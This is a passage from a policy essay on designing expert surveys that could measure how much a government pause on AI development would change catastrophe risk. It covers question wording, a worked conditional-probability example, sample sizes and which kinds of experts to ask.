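If a government is reassured by Maria's 5% and drops its plans to regulate, the risk rises to 20% by her own estimate. High estimates can also be misread. Someone who answers 30% may be assuming that governments will try a pause and that it will fail, in which case the 30% is not an argument for trying one.

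### What a survey would have to ask

A survey could inform a decision about a pause only if it described a specific one, including which systems it covers, which countries take part, how long it lasts and how compliance is verified. Respondents could then estimate the probability of an extinction-level outcome with and without the pause, and the difference would be the missing figure for how much the pause changes that risk.

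Two existing surveys have part of this design. The MIT study of 272 experts compared risks with and without cost-effective precautions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that the precautions lowered every estimate but left all 24 risks above 5%. It adds that many risk management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and that five of the risks still exceeded that level. This suggests the experts saw a need for stronger measures, but we can't tell whether they would have expected a pause to lower the risks further.

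The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, asked about the other half of the problem, which is how much risk people will accept. It surveyed 111 national security professionals, according to Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*. They gave the probability of an AI catastrophe and also the probability at which they would stop pushing for US leadership in AI. For 61%, the risk had already reached their own limit, as the think tank reports in *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. This is much more informative than a probability alone, because 5% may be unbearable to one person and acceptable to another. Even so, the question assumes that giving up the lead would reduce the danger, and a respondent who expects a less careful country to take over might disagree. (The Future of Life Institute supported the project.)

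The median expert on the LEAP panel put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, but the eight-point difference is not an estimate of how much a pause would reduce the risk. In most of the futures where progress is slow, the reason is probably that AI turned out to be hard to build. During a pause, AI would still be easy to build, and chips and research ideas would accumulate while people chose not to build it, so the slowdown could end suddenly.

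Even a direct question can mislead if it asks about the risk "if there is a pause". Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and governments are more likely to pause if early accidents show that it is dangerous. Experts could then give a higher risk if there is a pause than if there isn't, even if they think a pause would reduce the risk.

| | Chance of a pause | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause |
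|---|---|---|---|
| AI turns out dangerous | 60% | 20% | 15% |
| AI turns out fairly safe | 10% | 2% | 1% |

The pause reduces the risk in both rows. But someone who holds these views and reasons correctly would put the risk at 13% if there is a pause and 7.5% if there isn't, because a pause would be a sign that AI had turned out to be dangerous. A careless reader would conclude that pausing nearly doubles the risk. To get the comparison a government needs, the organizers should instead ask respondents to imagine that governments start a pause on a given date, whatever has happened by then. The answers would be 8% with the pause and 11% without it.

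AI Impacts usually tests wordings on separate random groups, but that would take too many respondents here. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, each group would need about 6,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point reduction. The total of 12,600 is more than four times the number who have answered any ESPAI round. Asking each person for both probabilities would require far fewer people. Respondents might then feel obliged to make the second number lower, so a random half should get the two questions in the opposite order, and the form should say that a pause could also raise the risk.

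Surveys about a pause should include experts other than AI researchers. AI researchers are well placed to judge what safety research could achieve in an extra year, and whether that research would need newer models to study. Diplomats and arms control specialists are better placed to judge whether China would honor an agreement, or whether an inspector could find a hidden data center. A survey could ask each group separate questions and combine the answers, for example by multiplying the chance that a pause holds by the reduction in risk if it does, then subtracting any extra risk if it fails.
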